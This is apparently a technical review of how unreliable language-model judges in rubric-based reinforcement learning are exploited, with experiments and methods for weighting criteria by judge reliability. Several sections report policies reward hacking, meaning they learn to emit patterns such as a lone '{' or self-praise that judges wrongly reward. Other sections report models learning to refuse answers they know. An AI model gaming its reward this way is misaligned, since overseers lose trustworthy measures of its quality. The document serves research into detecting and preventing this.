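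The benchmark scores are more direct evidence about neglect. The judge scored the rubric as well as before, and the only change was a bonus for a worthless feature. Every biased run ended below the run without a bonus, and four of the six ended below the untrained model, which scored 42.8 and 31.7 on the two datasets. Self-praise lowered scores the most on both datasets, even though the policy learned it last. It also had the lowest odds ratios. The selection formula for correlated criteria predicts this, because rewarding a feature that is more common in poor answers lowers quality.

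In the two remaining settings, blessings in instruction tasks and the layout in medical answers, the policy never exploited the bonus. The researchers suspect that these features were too rare in the policy's responses. All the runs used one small policy and a large bonus, worth half the range of the rubric score. To check the rubric judge, two of the researchers scored responses from 24 training steps. On a scale from 0 to 1, their scores differed from the judge's by 0.095 on average.

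### Which flaw a policy exploits first

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), Lyu, Zhao and Qin at Columbia University tried to predict exploitation from the judge's natural flaws. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. A language model judge compared each answer with the correct one and returned yes or no. Such judges sometimes accept a lone "{", the words "Thought process:" or a mere claim that the answer is correct.

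The researchers define a pattern's exposure as the share of the starting policy's responses that consist of it, multiplied by the share of those responses that the judge wrongly accepts. Each training step used 256 responses. A pattern that makes up 4% of them, and that the judge accepts 30% of the time, receives about 3 false rewards per step. One that makes up 0.3%, and that the judge accepts 90% of the time, receives about 0.7. If a pattern takes over after a certain number of rewards, the first should take over sooner, even though the judge accepts the second at a higher rate.

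The untrained policy produced such patterns only 19 times in 174,760 responses. The researchers therefore added 14 kinds of pattern to a short round of fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, each at 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. They rotated these shares across three starting policies so that a pattern's frequency did not depend on how readily judges accepted it.

The policy exploited at least one pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs. In six later runs, the researchers added only two patterns, chosen so that exposure was higher for one and one of exposure's two factors was higher for the other. The table shows how often each measure, taken before training, was highest for the pattern the policy exploited first.

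| Runs with exploitation | Exposure | Judge's false-positive rate alone | Policy's frequency alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main runs (12) | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| Two added patterns (6) | 6 | 2 | 4 |

In the main runs, exposure was a better predictor than the judge's false-positive rate (p = 0.031). Its advantage was smaller for predicting whether a policy exploits a pattern at all. Exposure ranked an exploited pattern above an unexploited one 97.4% of the time, compared with 93.7% for the false-positive rate alone. The judge's overall accuracy on ordinary answers did not help predict exploitation. The policy exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs on hard problems, but exploited a judge with 93.3% accuracy in only one of three.

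Exposure predicts how exploitation starts better than how it continues. In four of the six runs with two added patterns, the policy first exploited the more frequent pattern, although the judge accepted the other one more readily. In three of those four, the other pattern had taken over by step 300. Which pattern spreads first depends on what the policy already tends to produce. Once that pattern appears in most responses, only a pattern that the judge accepts more often can replace it.

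Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, which the untrained policy solved once or twice in eight attempts. Seven of 12 matched pairs of runs had exploitation on the hard problems alone, and none had it on the easy problems alone (p = 0.016, or 0.031 after correction for multiple tests). The way GRPO calculates advantages explains the direction of this difference. If a share q of a group of eight responses earns the reward, each rewarded response has an advantage of √(7(1 − q)/(8q)). This is 1.87 when the judge accepts 20% of responses and 0.70 when it accepts 64%, so a false reward receives a much larger advantage where real successes are rare. The mix of sources also differed between the hard and easy problems, which may have contributed.

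Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested one small policy and that their fine-tuning does not imitate how such patterns arise naturally. The 12 main runs with exploitation also started from only three policies. Without the added patterns, exploitation never began within 300 steps, so natural flaws of this kind may be harmless in a short run.

These results qualify the claim about unequal reliability, because a developer needs to know both a judge's J for accuracy and how often the policy already writes something that the judge mistakes for accuracy. Suppose a judge accepts a general warning about overcorrection in place of the safe bicarbonate dose. A policy that often adds such warnings will get false credit from the first training step, while one that never adds them may learn the dose instead. The result for hard problems suggests that accuracy is also at risk where a policy seldom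 gets the facts right, because a convincing wrong answer then has few correct ones to compete with. In a rubric, the other criteria would dilute this effect.

### Credit withheld from one kind of answer

A judge can also redirect training by failing to reward good answers. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained models with 7 and 8 billion parameters to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer earned a reward of 1 if the judge accepted it and 0 if not, while "I don't know" earned 0.5.

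Of the 750 training questions, 17 asked for the capital of a state that no longer exists, and the untrained Llama-3.1-8B answered 12 of them correctly. The researchers set the judge's verdicts on these 12 answers by hand and kept all its other verdicts fixed. They then asked the trained model for 187 other capitals of former states, such as the Ottoman Empire, all of which it had known before training. The model refused to name 5% of these capitals when the judge had accepted all 12 training answers, and 90% when the judge had rejected all 12. It still said "I don't know" to only 6% to 8% of questions overall, so a developer watching that figure would have missed the change.

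The model still knew the capitals it refused to name. Natural judges also caused such refusals. When Yue and Vance prevented the models trained with the strictest natural judges from saying "I don't know", the models correctly named at least 90% of the capitals they had refused to name. Two of four natural judges led Llama to refuse to name about 40% of the capitals, even when those judges accepted as many answers overall as an exact answer key. Random rejections at the same rate led it to refuse only 4% to 5%.

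Judge errors without a pattern hardly carry over to new questions. In another run, the judge accepted wrong answers according to an arbitrary code computed from the question and answer. The model memorized the wrong answers that earned rewards, but on new questions it produced accepted wrong answers no more often than chance. But a preference for long answers carried over to new questions in all eight runs that tested it. An error carries over when the model can recognize its pattern in the question or in the form of its own answer.

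In this experiment, a few verdicts led the policy to give up something it does well, but the experiment concerns one kind of question, not one quality among several. The option of saying "I don't know" also matters, because it earned the policy more reward than an answer the judge would reject. A rubric judge that cannot recognize the safe dose gives it the same credit as the unsafe one, so the policy has no comparable reason to stop giving the safe dose unless including it lowers the score on another criterion.

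### Damaging one criterion among several

No published experiment appears to have lowered a judge's sensitivity to one real quality while leaving its verdicts on the others unchanged. CHERRL and the Columbia study plant or measure false credit for unwanted features. The deletion test in *MetaRubric* measured how little some judges react when required content is missing, but did not vary that sensitivity between training runs. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that altered whole rubrics. Reversing the criteria cut the trained model's score from 23.4 to 2.9, while leaving some criteria out lowered it only gradually. These results fit the difference between a negative J and a small positive one, but they do not show what happens to a single damaged criterion when the others are intact.

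A direct test could use the setup of *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026), which trains models on school mathematics problems with equal weights on accuracy, clarity and conciseness. It scores all three by rule to keep judges' errors out of the reward. Researchers could give the accuracy rule the error rates of the earlier accuracy judge, which passed 70% of wrong answers and had a J of 0.2. In one set of runs, the rule would pass a random 70% of wrong answers. In another, it would pass wrong answers above a fixed length, set so that 70% of the starting model's wrong answers pass. J would be the same at the start of both sets, but in the second the model could raise its reward by writing longer wrong answers.

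A third set of runs would damage the clarity rule by the same amount and leave the accuracy rule intact. If each quality falls behind only when its own rule is damaged, poor detection is the cause. If accuracy falls behind whichever rule the researchers damage, it is probably just harder to learn.

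## Trials of weighting criteria by judge reliability

A designer who knows that a judge scores accuracy less reliably than clarity could either lower or raise accuracy's weight. Lowering it removes noise from the reward but also weakens the incentive for accuracy, which training may already neglect. Raising it restores the balance the designer intended but adds more of the judge's mistakes to the reward.

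### What each direction costs

In the earlier example with graded scores, two independent criteria are equally valuable and have equal true variances, but the judge scores one with a reliability of 0.9 and the other with 0.3. Animal breeders also have to choose weights when some of the traits they select for are hard to measure. Their standard solution, the Smith-Hazel index, uses the weights that maximise the expected gain in total value. For independent traits, each weight is the trait's value times the reliability of its measurement, so the weights here are 0.9 and 0.3, or 3 to 1. The table compares the gains per unit of selection intensity from this rule and three alternatives.

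| Weighting of raw scores | Gain, reliability 0.9 | Gain, reliability 0.3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.95 |
| By reliability (3 to 1) | 0.82 | 0.27 | 1.10 |
| Unreliable criterion dropped | 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 |
| By the inverse of reliability (1 to 3) | 0.18 | 0.54 | 0.72 |

Weighting by reliability raises the total gain from 0.95 to 1.10 but cuts the gain in the poorly detected quality from 0.47 to 0.27. This is an improvement only if more of one quality makes up for less of the other, as the Smith-Hazel rule assumes. For a patient, a clearer explanation does not make up for an unsafe dose of bicarbonate. If the designer considered the poorly detected quality three times as valuable as the other, the rule would give equal weights.

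Dropping the unreliable criterion gives the same total as equal weights in this example. With two independent criteria of equal value and equal true variance, dropping one raises the total only if its reliability is less than a third of the other's. There is little reason to use inverse weighting here, because unbiased noise on raw grades does not create an imbalance that needs correcting.

How much the poorly detected quality loses also depends on how the two qualities correlate. If they correlate at 0.5 and the breeder recalculates the weights accordingly, the poorly detected quality's gain falls only from 0.64 to 0.59, because selecting for the well-detected quality improves it too. At a correlation of −0.5, its gain falls from 0.27 to −0.07, so it ends up worse than it started.

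Yes/no verdicts do create an imbalance. If J is 0.90 for clarity and 0.20 for accuracy, the designer has to give accuracy 4.5 times the nominal weight of clarity to make their effective weights equal. When half of the responses meet each criterion, the selection formula gives approximate gains of 0.70 for clarity and 0.16 for accuracy at equal nominal weights, measured in standard deviations of true quality. At the adjusted weights, both gains are 0.24, so accuracy improves about 50% faster than before, while clarity loses two thirds of its gain. The accuracy verdicts then supply 93% of the variance in the reward, yet only about 6% of the reward's variance reflects whether answers are truly accurate. Increasing the weight further would achieve little, because even rewarding accuracy alone would raise its gain only to 0.25.

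The larger weight is dangerous if the policy can trigger the judge's errors. The earlier judge passes 50% of short wrong answers and 90% of long ones, so lengthening a short wrong answer raises its expected verdict by 0.4. At 4.5 times the weight, that padding is worth 1.8, twice as much as being clear.

Examination boards have faced a similar choice, because essays usually give less reliable scores than multiple-choice questions. Wainer and Thissen (1993) discussed this choice in *Combining Multiple-Choice and Constructed-Response Test Scores*, and Rudner (2001), in *Informed Test Component Weighting*, considered how weights affect both the reliability and the validity of a total score. If the two criteria in the graded example were the two parts of an exam, the total would have a reliability of 0.45 with equal weights, 0.75 with reliability weights and 0.90 without the essay. A board that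 cared only about reliability would therefore drop the essay and stop testing writing. The parts of a real exam usually correlate, which makes the trade-off milder. But students and teachers respond to what an exam counts, much as a policy responds to its reward, so dropping the essay may also make students worse at writing.

### Judging reliability from the ratings alone

The cheapest methods estimate reliability without any human labels. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-head Reward Aggregation Guided by Entropy*, proposed one called ENCORE for reward models that score responses on several safety rules, such as avoiding discrimination. They had Llama3-70B rate about 70,000 pairs of responses on ten rules, and calculated the entropy of each rule's ratings,

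H = −sum of p × log p,

where p is the share of responses that receive a particular rating. Entropy is zero if every response gets the same rating and highest if the judge uses all ratings equally often. The rules with higher entropy were worse at picking the response that people preferred, with a correlation of −0.93. ENCORE therefore makes each rule's weight proportional to exp(−H/2). A rule with ratings spread evenly over five values has an entropy of 1.61 and gets about half the weight of a rule with ratings split 90% to 10% between two values.

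Entropy is a poor measure of reliability in general, because a judge's ratings can also vary when the responses really differ. If half of the answers are accurate, a perfect yes/no judge of accuracy has the highest entropy possible with two ratings. A judge that passes everything has an entropy of zero and gets the largest weight, though it does not help compare responses. A proof given for the method shows that "maximally entropic" rules end up with almost no weight when a designer learns the weights from preferences. But it defines these as rules that do not rate correct responses above incorrect ones, so the result applies to uninformative rules, whatever their entropy. The strong correlation may be specific to these ten rules and the models that rated them.

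The published version, *ENCORE* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), reports results on the safety part of RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs in which one response is known to be better. The reward model picked the better response 88.5% of the time with entropy weights, 85.5% with equal weights and 86.0% with weights from a small trained network. Most of the gain over equal weights came from one of the five tests, which contains questions a model should refuse to answer and on which accuracy rose from 79.4% to 91.9%. Accuracy on three of the other tests changed by 0.1 points or less. With a different base model, overall accuracy rose from 77.7% to 83.1%, and the largest gain was on harmless requests that a model should answer.

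These results concern reward models, and nobody trained a policy on the new weights. They also measure how well the combined score matches a single preference label. A rule that catches a subtle harm human raters overlook would count as inaccurate in the correlation with entropy, and its weight could be reduced without lowering the score on such a test.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CalibratedRubric*, use agreement between judges instead. For each criterion, they count the responses on which all judges give the same verdict and estimate how measurable the criterion is as

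(responses with full agreement + 1) / (responses judged + 2).

They keep the criterion if this estimate exceeds a threshold. This method replaces a stricter one that kept a criterion only if the judges agreed on every response. Under their formula for independent errors, three judges who each make mistakes 5% of the time all agree on one response with a probability of 0.86, and on 20 responses in a row with a probability below 5%. The stricter method would therefore discard most criteria, whether good or bad.

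On JudgmentBench, a legal benchmark, filtering out criteria on which the judges disagreed raised agreement with human labels from a kappa of 0.604 to 0.743. The judges did not get better at any criterion, but the removed criteria are probably also the ones they get wrong most often. Filtering is useful for ranking finished models, which is CalibratedRubric's purpose. In a training reward, the same filter would leave the policy with no incentive to meet the removed criteria. Chen and colleagues call consistent judging necessary but not sufficient for expert endorsement. They use measurability only to decide whether to keep a criterion, and they weight it by how well it distinguishes the systems under test.

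### Dropping criteria when verdicts do not repeat

Yin and colleagues tested removing unreliable criteria during training. In *RAR²*, the policy writes 16 responses to each prompt, and the judge gives each response five verdicts on every criterion. The method compares the variation among the five verdicts on a single response with the variation in the average verdict across responses. The differences between responses are stable if half of the responses get five passes and the other half get none, but chance can explain them if every response gets two or three passes.

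Sixteen responses are too few for a precise estimate, so Yin and colleagues use a beta-binomial model. It assumes that each response has its own probability of passing, drawn from a beta distribution, and that its five verdicts are independent draws with that probability. From the pass counts, they calculate the probability that the averaged verdicts have a reliability of at least 0.5. If this probability is below 0.55, they remove the criterion from the reward for that group of responses, and the remaining criteria keep their relative weights. Criteria worth 8 points or more, positive or negative, always stay in the reward, as do those with too little evidence.

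Across five test sets, the method beat plain rubric rewards by an average of 3.1 points for a policy with 4 billion parameters and 3.7 points for one with 30 billion. It beat POW3R, a method that favours criteria on which the current responses differ, by 1.6 and 1.9 points. The plain version also averaged five verdicts per criterion, so the gain over it did not come from collecting more verdicts. The next table shows the smaller policy's scores with different parts of the method removed. PRBench consists of expert-written tasks in finance and law.

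| Criteria in the reward | HealthBench | PRBench, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| All | 46.2 | 18.7 |
| Random ones removed, as many as with the 0.55 threshold | 43.1 | 12.3 |
| Unreliable ones removed, threshold 0.40 | 46.7 | 18.9 |
| Unreliable ones removed, threshold 0.55 | 49.7 | 20.8 |
| Unreliable ones removed, threshold 0.70 | 44.6 | 18.5 |

Removing criteria at random did harm, so it matters which criteria are removed. The useful range of thresholds is narrow. At a threshold of 0.40, the method removed less than 2% of criteria and had little effect. At 0.70, it removed 26% on HealthBench, and the policy did worse than with the full rubric. Yin and colleagues partly justify their choice of 0.55 by these same test scores, which may make the method look slightly better than it would on new data.

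If the errors of the accuracy judge in the yes/no example were random on every attempt, this procedure would, with enough evidence, remove accuracy from the reward, reducing its effective weight from 0.20 to zero. Suppose the judge passes each accurate answer with probability 0.90 and each inaccurate one with probability 0.70, and half of the answers are accurate. Two verdicts on the same answer then correlate at only 0.06, and the average of five has a reliability of 0.25. Fifteen verdicts per answer would raise the reliability to 0.5.

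If the judge instead makes the same mistakes every time, always passing the same 70% of wrong answers, J is still 0.20. But its repeated verdicts are identical, so the method measures perfect reliability and keeps the criterion. The method therefore removes inconsistent errors, which mostly slow learning, and keeps consistent ones, which a policy might learn to trigger.

### Who scored the tests, and on which criteria

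*RAR²* scored its test responses with gpt-oss-120b, which had also given the training reward. If that judge consistently rewards some feature other than quality, a policy that learns to produce the feature will also score higher on the test. Yin and colleagues therefore also asked human experts to compare 100 pairs of responses on each of two benchmarks, without telling them which policy had written each response. On HealthBench, the experts preferred the policy trained with the reliability filter in 72 pairs and the one trained without it in 9. On PRBench, the counts were 79 and 18. This is good evidence that the overall improvement was real, but it does not show whether accuracy, or any other particular quality, improved.

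A separate comparison with experts is less convincing. On PRBench, plain verdicts disagreed with the experts' labels on 27.8% of items, where an item is one criterion applied to one response. With *RAR²*, only 1.8% of items had a pass verdict where the experts said fail, or the reverse. The method had removed about 15% of items. Even if all of these had been disagreements, almost 13% should have remained, since removing a criterion does not change the verdicts on the others. The experts chose between pass and fail for the plain method but could also choose "drop" for *RAR²*, so their labels may have changed between the two comparisons.

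Yin and colleagues included every criterion in the test scores, so a policy that neglected the criteria that the method removed would lose points. But they report no separate results for the criteria that were often removed, and the total score can hide a decline on them. Suppose these criteria carry 10% of the weight. If the policy improves by 5 points on the other criteria and falls by 10 on these, the total still rises by 3.5 points, about as much as the smaller policy gained on HealthBench. An unreliable judge also understates the decline. At a J of 0.20, a true fall of 10 points appears as a fall of 2.

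The exemption for criteria worth at least 8 points keeps the qualities that the rubric's writer considered most important in the reward, even when the judge's verdicts on them are unstable. The results therefore suggest that dropping some less important criteria helps, but they don't show that a designer can safely drop an important one because the judge is unreliable. The exemption also depends on the rubric's scale. In the bicarbonate rubric, the safe dose is worth only 5 points, so the exemption wouldn't cover it.

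Researchers could find out what happens to the removed criteria by having experts score them separately for a policy trained with the filter and one trained without it. If the filter mainly removes noise, the two policies should do about equally well on those criteria, and the filtered one might do better because it learns related skills faster.

### Rewards based on one underlying quality

Yazdani and colleagues change how much each verdict counts without dropping any criterion. They use item response theory, which educational testers developed to estimate a student's ability from answers to questions of varying difficulty. Here each response has an unknown overall quality z, and the probability that it meets a criterion is

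F(a × (z − b)),

where F is an S-shaped curve. The difficulty b is the quality at which a response has a 50% chance of passing, and the discrimination a determines how steeply the probability rises around that point. A small network predicts both numbers from the text of the prompt and the criterion, and training updates it with the latest verdicts. The reward is the value of z that best explains all of a response's verdicts, together with a prior that favours average quality.

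With a logistic curve, the order of the responses would depend only on the sum of the discriminations of the criteria they met. A criterion with a discrimination of 0.3 would then count a third as much as one with 0.9. Random errors by the judge flatten the curve and lower a, so this is a form of weighting by reliability. (Yazdani and colleagues use a normal curve, which lets the difficulty of the criteria affect the order as well.)

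The method could also harm subtle qualities. Discrimination measures how closely a criterion follows the one quality that all the criteria are supposed to share. If accuracy varies independently of clarity and completeness, and most of the rubric concerns those two, accuracy gets a low discrimination even with a perfect judge, because the calculation does not distinguish a separate quality from noise. Yazdani and colleagues limit their claims to rubrics with a shared target and suggest using several targets for rubrics with trade-offs.

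In the main experiment, a Qwen3.5-4B policy trained on reliability-weighted criteria met 1.7 percentage points more criteria than one trained on ordinary rubric points, averaged over four datasets. With two other policies, the differences were −0.2 and +0.1 points. Each condition had only one training run, so the average benefit may be close to zero. The gain with Qwen3.5-4B was larger on criteria that the untrained policy often failed. On medical and science prompts, it was 2.8 to 5.6 points in seven of eight difficulty bands, including all the hardest ones. This is encouraging for difficult qualities, although a criterion that is difficult to meet may still be easy to judge.

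Noise reduction probably explains little of this gain, because on average only 1.27% of repeated verdicts from the judge, GPT-5.5, differed from the consensus. The researchers tested noise separately by corrupting verdicts and measuring how closely the resulting advantages matched those from clean verdicts. When they corrupted 20% of verdicts on some of the criteria, their method was 1.3 to 5.1 points closer than a simple count of criteria met. When the errors affected all criteria equally, or when the judge became more lenient toward longer responses, the simple count was closer by 0.8 to 1.2 points. The method can shift weight away from a few noisy criteria if the rest are sound, but it does not protect against a bias toward length across the whole rubric.

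### Weighting responses instead of criteria

A judge may be reliable on most responses and unreliable only on unusual ones. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with four responses to a request for a brief, practical tip. A good response gets a reward of 8, but a long, repetitive one gets 20 and raises the group's average to 9. GRPO then discourages the good response, whose reward is below that average, and strongly reinforces the repetitive one.

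Their reward model predicts a range for each response's reward as well as a single value. A wide range means that the prediction is uncertain, and the method converts its width into an estimated noise variance. It then multiplies the response's advantage by

signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance of this response).

If the estimated noise variance is three times the signal variance, the response has a quarter of its usual influence on training. This weight is the reliability ratio calculated for a single response. The weighting helps if the reward model is uncertain about responses that exploit it. But the reward model may also be uncertain about an accurate answer that contains an unfamiliar fact, and the policy would then learn less from that answer.

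Pan and colleagues say in their abstract that the method reduces reward hacking, but they test only the reward model and leave training a policy to future work. They rank responses by estimated uncertainty and measure how well the model predicts rewards for the more certain half. The model explained 0.543, 0.794 and 0.985 of the variation on the three datasets, compared with 0.527, 0.770 and 0.955 for the best competing methods.

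A related approach subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from the reward. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the size of the penalty from a worst-case argument. If the possible rewards for a response follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the adjusted reward is

μ − σ²/(2β),

where β also sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. With β at 1, two responses with an average reward of 5 and variances of 0.5 and 4 end up with 4.75 and 3. The penalty makes a policy avoid answers on which a group of reward models disagrees. Hahami and colleagues point out that this helps only if the variance tracks what the reward models really don't know, and that reward models in a group can share the same failures. If they all accept the full bicarbonate dose, the variance is zero and so is the penalty.

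### Stable verdicts can still be wrong

All of these methods estimate reliability from the ratings, from repetition, from agreement or from a model's own uncertainty, none of which guarantees that the verdicts are right. The judge in *RAR²* repeated its verdicts more consistently when it always chose the most probable next word, but it agreed with experts less often, so Yin and colleagues kept the less stable judge. A judge without any randomness repeats its mistakes exactly, so every criterion would pass a test based on repetition as long as the verdicts differed between responses.

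Agreement between different judges looks like stronger evidence because they are less likely to share an error. Han and Kim tested this in *Agreement Without Alignment*. Five judges from three companies scored responses under a rubric, and a language model rewrote the parts of the rubric on which they disagreed most. As a control, it rewrote an equal number of other parts. On a set of news summaries, rewriting the disputed parts raised agreement between the judges from an alpha of 0.577 to 0.646, while the control left it almost unchanged at 0.572. The judges' agreement with experts did not detectably change, with a difference of −0.007 (95% confidence interval −0.037 to 0.021) on Kendall's tau, a measure of how similarly two sets of scores rank the same items.

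Agreement with experts was 0.022 higher after the control edits than after the edits to disputed parts, though this could be chance. On medical conversations and a set of chatbot dialogues, none of the changes met the researchers' criteria for an effect. Han and Kim attribute the result to the lack of human labels. When a criterion has two readings, a model can choose one and make it clear to all the judges, but the judges' verdicts don't show which reading the experts intended.

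One check shows how a stable mistake can arise. A medical criterion said that a response should fail if it asked the user for more information. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that a response consisted of such questions and should fail, but then marked the criterion as met. GPT-6 Luna, at its lowest reasoning setting, also passed the response. Haiku's verdicts practically never changed in repeated runs on medical conversations, so repetition would not have exposed this kind of error.

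Weights fitted to known outcomes avoid this problem. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) fits such weights for rubrics that score the work of coding agents. The method starts from weights assigned by a language model and searches for weights that rank past attempts in the order of their actual results. It also perturbs the judge's scores during the search so that the chosen weights do not depend on small errors. A criterion with consistent but irrelevant verdicts would lose its weight under this method. However, the method requires known outcomes, and because the weights are fitted to predict overall success, they may not preserve the designer's priorities among separate qualities.

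### When to lower a weight and when to raise it

Before changing any weights, a designer needs repeated verdicts from each judge, and verdicts from a reference judge, on a sample of the policy's own responses. The repeated verdicts show how much of a judge's error is random. Comparing the judge's verdicts with the reference judge's gives J, which also reflects errors the judge makes consistently.

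If the error is mostly random from one verdict to the next, averaging more verdicts works better than changing the weights. In the graded example, averaging five verdicts on the unreliable criterion raises its reliability from 0.3 to 0.68. With equal weights, each quality then gains 0.62, for a total of 1.25. This total is higher than the one from weighting by reliability, and neither quality is sacrificed. Averaging requires five times as many verdicts, but only for the unreliable criteria.

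Lowering a criterion's weight makes sense when the criterion is minor and more verdicts would be too expensive or would still leave it noisy. *RAR²*, which exempts important criteria, supports this use. Lowering the weight is safest when the quality it measures tends to improve along with the others. If that quality conflicts with something the judge detects well, a lower weight can turn slow improvement into decline, as at the correlation of −0.5 above.

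Raising a criterion's weight makes sense when J is positive but low, the quality it measures matters in its own right, and the policy cannot easily trigger the judge's errors. The designer should then divide the nominal weight by J, measured against the reference, and accept slower progress on the other criteria. Raw grades do not need this correction if their errors average zero. But if the designer standardises the grades, the less reliable criterion in the graded example needs 1.7 times the weight of the other to restore equal gains.

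When the judge rewards imitations of the quality a criterion is meant to measure, the designer should lower that criterion's weight or remove it until a better judge or a more specific criterion is available. Without the criterion, training can weaken the quality wherever it conflicts with the remaining criteria, so the designer may also have to lower their weights or stop training earlier.

Some methods combine both directions. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics Beyond Evaluation*, group criteria into capabilities and give extra credit for the capability in which the policy is furthest below a target. The credit grows with the shortfall and shrinks when the estimate of the shortfall is unreliable. They report gains of up to 7.6 points over other reinforcement learning methods on scientific questions. The method also prompts the policy to practise its weak capabilities, so the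 weighting may account for only part of the gains. It also uses the judge's scores to find weaknesses. The accuracy judge in the yes/no example passes 80% of answers when only half are accurate, so a method that relied on its scores could miss the quality that most needed improvement.

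## Trials of other corrections

Reweighting a criterion does not make the judge better at detecting the quality it is meant to measure. A stronger judge would detect it better, but in Yang and colleagues' experiments the reference judge cost at least 20 times as much as the training judge. Researchers have therefore looked for cheaper corrections. Some improve an existing judge's verdicts. Others keep the verdicts and change which criteria count most at a given moment, how the reward combines them, or how easily the policy can exploit the criteria.

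### Splitting broad criteria

The results of *SLR-Eval* suggested that judges do better when a criterion names the point to look for. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) automates the move from broad criteria to narrow ones. A language model writes criteria for a prompt after seeing eight sample responses. If more than two of the eight meet a criterion, the model splits it into narrower ones. Filters then discard criteria that duplicate others or favour a weak model's responses over a strong model's. The process stops after 15 rejected proposals, and the average rubric grows from about 7 criteria to 20.

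Shen and colleagues tested the criteria on JudgeBench, using 350 pairs of GPT-4o responses in which one response is known to be better. The table shows how often GPT-4o, acting as the judge, picked the better one.

| Criteria given to the judge | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| None | 55.6% |
| Written from the prompt alone | 42.9% |
| Written with sample responses in view | 66.8% |
| Also split and filtered | 70.0% |
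| Also reweighted so that overlapping criteria count less | 73.3% |

Most of the gain here came from writing the criteria with sample responses in view, which added 11.2 points, while splitting and filtering added only 3.2. On a larger set of human votes from Chatbot Arena, however, criteria written with samples in view did slightly worse than no criteria (64.7% against 67.1%), and splitting and filtering raised the figure to 71.2%. When the researchers replaced the samples from Gemini 2.5 Pro with ones from a small Llama model, the split criteria scored 54.3% on JudgeBench, below the result with no criteria.

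They also used the criteria to train Qwen3-4B, which gained 12.5 points on completeness and 5.5 on accuracy on difficult HealthBench prompts. Accuracy still improved less, perhaps because judges detect it less well or because it is harder to learn.

Shen and colleagues acknowledge two ways the method can go wrong. Splitting too far produces criteria that track quirks of the sample responses, such as their style. The filter, which assumes that the stronger model gives the better response, can also fail where people prefer caution, brevity or an honest statement of uncertainty. If the stronger model recommended all 780 milliequivalents of bicarbonate and the weaker one advised a partial dose, the filter would discard the criterion that matters most.

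*RuACT* splits a criterion during training once every response in a group passes it. A judge that passes every answer on accuracy saturates that criterion in this way, and changing the criterion's weight then cannot make it distinguish between answers. In one medical training run, all eight responses passed 35.7% of the criteria and all eight failed another 25.2%. An independent judge that gave finer scores found differences in quality on 71% of the initially saturated criteria it examined.

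For a saturated criterion, a language model proposes narrower ones without seeing the responses. The method keeps up to three on which the current responses receive different verdicts, and gives them half of the original criterion's weight. With these finer criteria, the reward agreed with an independent judge about which of two responses was better 60.8% of the time, up from 57.7%. When the researchers shuffled the finer criteria, the reward separated even more pairs of responses, but agreement fell to 53.6%. A criterion can therefore distinguish responses without distinguishing good ones from bad ones. Splitting alone raised the trained 4-billion-parameter policy's average score from 56.5% to 57.3%. (The full method also teaches the policy to meet criteria that all its responses fail, and reached 59.1%.)

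Other studies differ on how much detail helps. *Time to REFLECT* (2026), which tests judges of AI research agents, found that judging small parts of an agent's work consistently caught more failures than judging the whole. Explicit criteria improved the judging of final reports, but the added structure could distract judges that struggle with long texts. *RubricEval* (2026) found that judges are more accurate when they assess one criterion at a time, but this requires a separate call for each criterion. For 20 criteria and 16 responses, that means 320 calls per prompt instead of 16. A survey, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), concludes that the right level of detail depends on the task.

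*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) suggests a reason for the disagreement. When judges had the official answer, removing the detailed criteria made no measurable difference to their grades. Without the official answer, every judge's grades were further from those produced with the full rubric. Splitting probably helps most when it gives the judge information it lacked, as the bicarbonate rubric does by naming the safe dose. *Rubric-Grounded RL* provides such information by giving the judge a source passage that the policy cannot see.

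None of this helps with a fault that no criterion mentions. Yang and colleagues describe RIFL, a method that adds the same penalties for known faults to every rubric. Such penalties could give more weight to avoiding false statements, which carried little weight in the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues studied. But somebody has to write the penalties, and the judge still has to recognise false statements.

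### Giving checkable criteria to a program

Some narrow criteria need no judgment. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes RLR³, a method that handles these criteria separately, and tests it on questions about images. For a checkable criterion, a language model extracts a value from the response, such as a number or a time, and a program compares it with the right answer. The language model does not see the right answer, so it cannot copy it. An ordinary judge scores the remaining criteria. In the bicarbonate rubric, a program could check the recommended dose, while a judge would assess the explanation.

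The researchers measured how often the reward gave credit to responses built to be wrong or incomplete.

| Method | No final answer | Wrong but plausible | Built to fool the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program checks, right answer hidden | 11.5% | 5.6% | 18.0% |
| No program checks | 15.1% | 7.1% | 21.2% |
| Program checks, right answer visible | 15.7% | 7.5% | 22.4% |

The program reduced false credit only when the extracting model could not see the right answer. On ordinary responses, all three methods were about 95% accurate, so a test on those alone would not have shown the difference. Extraction remains a weak point. Among responses built to fool the judge, 21.4% of checkable criteria received false credit, compared with 13.7% of other criteria.

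Policies trained with RLR³ averaged 0.8 to 1.7 points higher over 15 benchmarks than policies rewarded only for the final answer. The RLR³ policies were also trained on more criteria, so the comparison does not show how much the program contributed. The method also depends on how many criteria a program can check. A program could check about 61% of the criteria in the data that Yu and colleagues used to train and test their judge. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, a language model classified none of the 75 criteria in rubrics for summaries, medical conversations and chatbot dialogues as checkable by a program.

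### Better detection in dairy breeding

Dairy breeding is a long-run example of what better detection can do. Breeders selected heavily for milk yield for decades, and their cows' fertility declined. Fertility has low heritability, so genes account for only a small share of the differences between cows, much as quality accounts for little of the variation in an unreliable judge's scores. High-yielding cows also tend to be less fertile. The selection formula for correlated criteria predicts a decline under these conditions.

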